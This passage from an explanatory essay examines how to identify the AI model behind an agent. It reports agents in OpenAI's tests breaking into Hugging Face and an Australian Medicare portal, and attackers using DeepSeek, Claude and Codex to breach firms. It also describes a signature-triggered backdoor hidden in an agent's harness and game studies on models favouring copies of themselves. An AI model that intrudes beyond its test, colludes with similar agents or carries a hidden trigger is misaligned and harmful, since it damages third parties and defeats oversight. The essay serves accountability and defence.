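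Making the connection took nine days from the first break-in, and luck played a part. The activity behind the 19 July alert had not contributed to the intrusion at Hugging Face, so the connection might have taken much longer if the agents had been quieter inside OpenAI that day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also failed to act on several earlier warning signs. On 27 June, for instance, staff investigated an alert, traced it to an ExploitGym run and decided there was no need to stop the test.

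Besides its own server records, Hugging Face had some of the agent's logs. It retrieved them from an outside server while stopping the intrusion, according to its later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). It used the logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, which it matched to commands and to answers submitted in the test. On 16 July it still could not name the model; an agent's logs can record everything it did without identifying the model behind it.

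Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", but OpenAI's much more specific records let it tell the two models' actions apart. OpenAI attributes the main chain of break-ins to the unreleased model and lists what individual GPT-5.6 agents did, such as reading ten protected rows of a dataset.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In the second case, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending obtained non-public files from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect this, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

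OpenAI found the access while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. They first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

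Albanese and many news reports put the delay at 84 days, counting from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email. In Australian time, the access took place early on 19 June, so the delay was just under 83 days. OpenAI took about 54 days to find and document the access, then waited another 29 before telling the agency. OpenAI apologises in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and concedes that it should have handled its response better.

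The attribution depends on OpenAI's own statement. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability, which showed that someone could have entered this way, but not who did. OpenAI's claim is still credible because it had nothing to gain by falsely admitting to an intrusion.

OpenAI's account of what the agent did is harder to assess. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported on 25 September that neither side had released the agent's logs. Archived copies of the portal's code directed visitors to an address that required no login, so some researchers doubted that the agent had needed to hack anything. But in an email that ministers released later, OpenAI said the model had run instructions on the server, read parts of its program files and created a small test file. The logs could show exactly what happened. In November the government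 published the recommendations of its review, but not the findings.

### Files that attackers left exposed

Investigators traced two other agents without a developer's help. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, could read an attacker's files because the attacker's own agent had exposed them. The agent had responded to a command sent over Telegram by starting a file server in the attacker's home directory, which made the whole workspace public. Unit 42 established from the settings and session logs that the agent ran on DeepSeek in the harness Hermes Agent. It published its findings on 30 July, according to IT Brew, twelve weeks after the session it describes in most detail.

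Unit 42 had access to the attacker's workspace but found no chat logs showing what OpenAI's Codex had done. The attacker had configured Codex to limit the storage of its responses. The attacker had also routed both Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code through another company's proxy, which made the requests harder to trace, and had switched off an attribution header in Claude Code.

These precautions did not hide everything from the model developer. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that violated its policies. Before Unit 42 shared its findings, OpenAI had also disabled an account that it believes belonged to the campaign. Unit 42 had thus noticed the attacker from the attacker's files, and OpenAI had independently noticed the same attacker from activity on its own service.

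None of the attacks in Unit 42's report that DeepSeek ran by itself fully succeeded. The confirmed damage, including the theft of data from three organisations, came from attacks that the human operator carried out manually. One of those organisations could easily read that DeepSeek was behind the campaign and wrongly blame an AI agent for a break-in by a human. Unit 42 identified the operator, who works under the names "knaithe" and "KnYuan", partly from public activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, which is evidence about the operator and not about the model.

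*Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes how the other attacker took over somebody else's server, installed Claude Code and Codex on it, and used them to attack other targets. The server's owner copied the attacker's working directory before cleaning the machine. The directory contained the agents' complete session logs, including the attacker's prompts and the models' reasoning. The attacker had used Claude for most of the work. OpenAnalysis examined the files and found evidence that the attacker had compromised at least 14 companies, as VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* reports.

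### Records, mistakes and fingerprints

| Case | What the affected party saw | Who named the model or developer | Main evidence | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The intrusion and thousands of actions, but not the model | OpenAI | OpenAI's records, matched with Hugging Face's | 9 days from the first break-in |
| Medicare portal | Nothing | OpenAI | OpenAI's records | About 54 days to find, 83 to tell the agency |
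| DeepSeek in Hermes Agent | At most, scans and failed attacks by the agent | Unit 42 | Settings and logs that the agent exposed | Published 12 weeks after the main recovered session |
| Claude Code and Codex on a hijacked server | The attacker's working directory | The server's owner and OpenAnalysis | Session logs left on the server | The owner copied the files before cleaning the server |

In all four cases, the identification came from a developer's records or an attacker's mistake, not from a fingerprint. In a smaller, separate case, Pasquini and colleagues used a public decoy to attribute an attack to DeepSeek-V4.1 without a developer's records or exposed files. The agent must have declared that name itself, so the case is evidence that asking an agent can work, but not that fingerprinting can.

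None of these accounts describes anyone trying a fingerprint, so they are not evidence that fingerprints fail in real investigations. Investigators who had the attacker's settings did not need one, and OpenAI could look up which model had performed each action. When developers' records exist, they are better evidence than any fingerprint, but someone has to know what to look for in them. OpenAI and Hugging Face had credentials, an account and a server name to compare. In the Medicare portal case, OpenAI had no complaint from a victim to guide it and found the access only through a general review of past runs.

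The record also leaves out every agent that nobody traced, which biases it towards agents that are easier to trace. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents carry out 100 intrusions in a year. Twenty involve agents that escaped from developers' tests, and 80 involve criminals running open models on their own computers. If developers find half of their escaped agents and 5 per cent of the criminals expose their files, the public will learn the origin of ten escaped agents and four criminal ones. Escaped agents will then make up 71 per cent of the traced cases but only 20 per cent of the intrusions. This bias also makes developers' records look more useful than they are across all intrusions.

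Several of the reported cases arose during developers' own tests. Besides the two OpenAI incidents, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*.

Agents that run on open models are harder to trace because there may be no provider with a log. Hugging Face analysed the July intrusion with the open model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, partly so that no sensitive data would leave them. An attacker who ran a model this way would leave no record with a model provider. Unless the attacker made a mistake, the victim would have to rely on a decoy or a fingerprint. Fingerprints may therefore matter most in the cases missing from the table.

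### Asking the developers

If an unknown agent broke into the laboratory's ordering system, the laboratory could ask model developers to search their records. In the cases above, such contact depended on existing relationships. OpenAI knew Hugging Face as a customer, and Unit 42 compared findings with OpenAI's security staff, but Services Australia learned of the access through an inbox its staff checked once a day.

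At a hearing on 6 October, Australia's parliament questioned Anthropic, which had no known part in the Medicare incident. Anthropic said that it had reviewed its transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The reliability of such an answer depends on how thorough the review was. By early October, OpenAI had given notice of a sixth site, after earlier reports of four affected government systems.

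The laboratory could make a search easier by supplying exact times, network addresses and the names of any accounts the agent had used. It could ask about a stolen password without revealing it by sending a hash, which the developer could compare with hashes of the credentials in its agents' logs. A match would be strong evidence if the password was long, random and not already public.

A legal duty to notify victims would help those who, like Services Australia, don't know they have anything to ask about. In Australia, developers decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament they would welcome a duty to report them, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

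On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. The review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, according to the wording quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), although some news reports said the government was introducing it. Albanese said that national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, would specify how companies must notify the government. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the deadline for reports is still unclear, and that companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027.

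The effect of a notification deadline depends on when it starts. If OpenAI had had to notify Services Australia within three days of documenting the access, the agency would have heard after about 57 days instead of 83. The deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet found the access in its own records. To shorten that period, the law would also have to require developers to monitor their agents' outside connections or search their logs regularly.

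## Does knowing the model tell you how the agent will behave?

Suppose the laboratory knows that Northfield's agent runs on Claude Opus 5.5. It still wants to know whether the agent will lower its price, mention a defect in the reagent or keep to its offer. Knowing the model helps predict this only if agents on the same model behave alike in these ways, and differently from agents on other models.

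### What agents do with a name

Choi and colleagues, who tested whether models recognise each other's writing, also ran three experiments in which they told a model the name of the model it was dealing with. In the first, one model wrote explanations to help another solve mathematics problems. When the explainer knew the solver's name, weaker solvers such as Mistral-7B became up to 10 per cent more accurate, apparently because they received more structured explanations. Strong solvers such as DeepSeek R1 gained almost nothing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations worked about equally well whether or not it knew the solver's name.

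In the second experiment, a model answered each question twice, once after being told which model would judge the answers and once without being told. Judges mostly chose the answer written for them, but when DeepSeek judged its own answers, the tailored ones won only 0.63 times for every loss.

In the third experiment, on attacks against a model's safety training, knowing the target's name made some attacks more effective, but the overall effect was not significant. Models that adapted more to known judges also tended to gain more from knowing their target. The correlation was 0.39, so differences in adaptation accounted for only about 16 per cent of the variation in that gain.

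The model names given in these experiments were all correct. An agent that has to guess its counterpart's model may tailor its behaviour to the wrong one.

### Playing against a copy

In a game, an experimenter can change how the other player is described while keeping the rules the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

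Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a score for how similar the other player was to them. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70 per cent when similarity was 80 per cent, and fell to zero when similarity was 100 per cent.

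A simple calculation can justify the switch. Suppose both players are about to defect, and one considers cooperating instead. If it expects the other to change its mind in the same way with probability *b*, cooperating pays when

$$2b + 0\,(1-b) > 1, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad b > \tfrac12$$

One way of reasoning treats a player's own choice as evidence of what a similar player will choose. A player that instead considers only what its choice causes will defect even against an exact copy, because it can't change what the copy does. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason in the second way.

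Even an uninformative similarity score can influence a model. Gemini and Claude cooperated more at high scores even when they were told in the prompt that the scores came from random dice rolls or coin tosses. Northfield's agent might therefore get better terms just by claiming to run on the same model as the laboratory's agent.

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) found that false labels also affected groups of agents. Groups of 9 to 25 agents, running on small open models, had to elect a leader or vote members out. When the agents could see each other's model families, the groups split by family, and the success rate fell from 96 to 81 per cent. They also split when the researchers shuffled the labels or replaced them with colours, but not when there were no labels.

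Telling a model that it is playing against a copy of itself can also reduce cooperation. In a game from Long and Teplica (2025), *The AI in the Mirror*, each player received 10 points per round and could put some into a shared pot. Long and Teplica falsely told GPT-4o in some prompts that its opponent was GPT-4o, and in others that it was "another AI agent". When they instructed both players to favour the common good, GPT-4o put in 2.3 points less if it was told it was playing against GPT-4o. When they instructed both to be selfish, it put in 3.0 points more. After they reworded the prompts and stopped repeating the opponent's name every round, the differences shrank to 0.5 points less with the common-good instructions and 0.1 points more with the selfish ones.

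Knowing that an opponent is an AI may affect a model's play more than knowing which AI it is. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) asked 28 models to guess two thirds of the average guess, a game in which perfectly rational players all answer 0. For the 21 models that clearly distinguished between opponents, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against other AI models. Describing the opponents as AI models "like you" lowered guesses by only another 1.15 points on average. Kim interprets the results as evidence of self-awareness, but a general expectation that AI models calculate well would explain most of them.

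A single word in the prompt can strongly affect how some newer models behave. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) simulated an environment where models earn credits to pay for their own computing and shut down if they run out. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted shutdown to give 10,000 credits to a copy that the prompt called its "continuation", but almost never did so when the prompt called the same copy a "fork". Claude Fable 5.1 accepted shutdown to help nearly any counterpart. Perrault and Wilder warn that current models don't seem to have stable dispositions in such situations, so the results may not predict behaviour elsewhere.

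### The same model under different instructions

Models given the same instructions can behave very differently. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of identical agents decided how much to contribute to a shared pot, without a manager or any communication. Claude cooperated 100 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 64 per cent, Grok 16 per cent and Qwen 0 per cent.

The broadest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), covers 25 models and 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Models also differed in when they stopped cooperating. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the first nine rounds of a ten-round game but never in the last, while Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in that round. A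 buyer who recognised an agent as Gemini 3 Pro might therefore avoid telling it that an order was the buyer's last.

These comparisons are imperfect because Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies, such as copying the opponent's last move, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other models. The developer's name is also an unreliable guide to behaviour over time. Among OpenAI's models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent over several generations of Google's Flash models.

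Affonso reports that the developer explained more of the variation than model size, reasoning ability or generation did. But the study did not test different goals and personalities at scale, so it can't show whether the developer matters more than the instructions. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) varied both by having four models produce aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies for a repeated game. The table shows how often the strategies cooperated when both players had the same attitude.

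| Model | Both aggressive | Both cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 0% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1% | 100% |

An observer who knew that both players were Claude and thought the two attitudes equally likely would do best to predict about 50 per cent cooperation. That prediction would be wrong by about 50 percentage points whichever attitude the players had. An observer who knew the attitude but not the model could predict the column average, 13 or nearly 100 per cent, and would be wrong by at most 29 points. In this experiment, cooperation depended far more on the instructions than on the model. However, the researchers chose opposite attitudes, and the instructions of two real suppliers might differ much less.

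The structure of the game also affects behaviour. Gemini 3 Flash defected essentially every time in Kundu and colleagues' single-round game when the prompt did not mention similarity, but it cooperated 56.8 per cent of the time in Affonso's repeated games. The payoffs and prompts also differed, so repetition may not explain the whole gap.

Some models behave consistently across settings. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma when it did not reason explicitly, however much of the game's history it could see. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found that human cooperation fell from 56.1 to 28.5 per cent when partners changed between rounds, while several models kept cooperating by default.

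Most evidence on the harness's effect comes from browsing. Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifiers did little better than guessing when a familiar model ran in an unfamiliar harness, so the harness changed where and when the agents clicked. This doesn't show that the harness changed how honest or generous they were. None of these experiments isolated the effect of changing an agent's tools or its principal.

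The model's name gives the laboratory better evidence of the agent's skill than of its aims. In Project Deal, the stronger Claude model got better prices. But Northfield sets the lowest price its agent will accept, and another supplier using the same model may set quite a different limit.

### A hidden change that tests can't find

Someone could also have deliberately given the model a backdoor, which makes it respond differently to a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues (2022) proved that whoever controls a classifier can add a backdoor that no efficient test can find from the classifier's answers.

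Their construction uses a digital signature as the trigger. Let *h* be the original classifier, which answers each input *x* with 0 or 1. The altered version reads one part of the input as a message *m* and another part as a possible signature *s*:

$$\tilde h(x) = \begin{cases} 1-h(x) & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature on } m \\ h(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Someone with the private key can slightly alter any input so that it contains a valid signature, which reverses the answer. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two versions differ. If each attempt had a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of success, the chance of succeeding in a trillion attempts would be about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. Seeing one input that triggers the reversal wouldn't help the tester create another.

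The proof rests on these assumptions:

- No efficient program can forge the signatures. Cryptographers widely believe this of the standard schemes, but nobody has proved it.
- The tester has a realistic amount of computing power.
- The tester sees only inputs and answers. Someone who read the program could notice the signature check.

Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden from someone who can read the weights, but only for certain simple kinds of network and under further assumptions.

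The theorem is about classifiers, but an operator could use the same method in an agent's harness. Northfield's software could check every incoming message for a signature and give the agent different instructions if it found one. The laboratory's fingerprints would all correctly identify the model as Claude Opus 5.5, and the agent would behave normally until a signed message arrived. Recognising the model therefore does not rule out a hidden change. An attestation could reveal that Northfield had altered reviewed software, but not that the reviewers had missed a backdoor. The theorem shows that such backdoors are possible, but it is not evidence that suppliers use them.

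### Preparing for a known model

The developer of the laboratory's agent can prepare it for counterparts by running thousands of practice negotiations against Claude Opus 5.5, instructed to be honest, aggressive or deceptive, to see which tactics lose money. The developer can then train the agent on the results or store them for the agent to look up. Affonso measured changes between generations, so the developer would have to repeat this work for new releases.

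A developer can't rehearse against a private variant it can't access. If Northfield has fine-tuned Qwen on old sales letters, the developer can practise against the public Qwen or a version trained on similar letters, but either may bargain differently from Northfield's version.

During the negotiation, the laboratory's agent has only one conversation to learn from. It can base its first estimate of how its counterpart will behave on the model's name, and revise that estimate if the counterpart acts differently. It can also ask for terms that protect the laboratory whichever model is answering, such as a sample before the order or payment after delivery. These terms would still help if the counterpart had a backdoor.

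### Should agents be identifiable?

Accountability is the main argument for making agents identifiable. If an agent causes damage, the victim needs to know whom to contact and whose records to search. Hugging Face waited nine days to learn that the agents in its systems were OpenAI's. An identifier might have shortened that wait, though agents that break into other people's systems are the least likely to carry one. Identification can also help agents work together, as it did for the weaker solvers in Choi and colleagues' experiment.

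The same information helps malicious websites choose attacks that suit an agent's model. A seller could also, for example, quote higher prices to agents whose models bargain badly. Kundu and colleagues add that agents may collude against their users or third parties if they recognise each other as similar.

Operators lose some privacy as well. Thousands of companies may use the same public model, but if only one uses a particular fine-tuned variant, the variant's name identifies the company. Competitors could recognise that company's agent whenever it asked them for a price.

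Much of this conflict disappears if different people receive different information. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend showing agents only what they need to know about each other's capabilities, while the software that coordinates them records their models for debugging and accountability. Choi and colleagues similarly suggest hiding models' names during evaluations.

Strangers on the web have no shared coordinator, but the laboratory could learn who must honour the offer from a credential that names the principal. Northfield could keep a record of the model and hand it over if a court or investigator asked. The laboratory would then bargain without knowing how capable its counterpart was, and would have to trust Northfield to keep an honest record.

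Hiding the model's name gives only partial protection, because a determined attacker can still try to fingerprint the agent. But fingerprinting is slower and less certain than reading the exact model from a published name, which any website could do. Secrecy also disadvantages honest customers, who are less likely than attackers to bother to fingerprint a supplier's agent.
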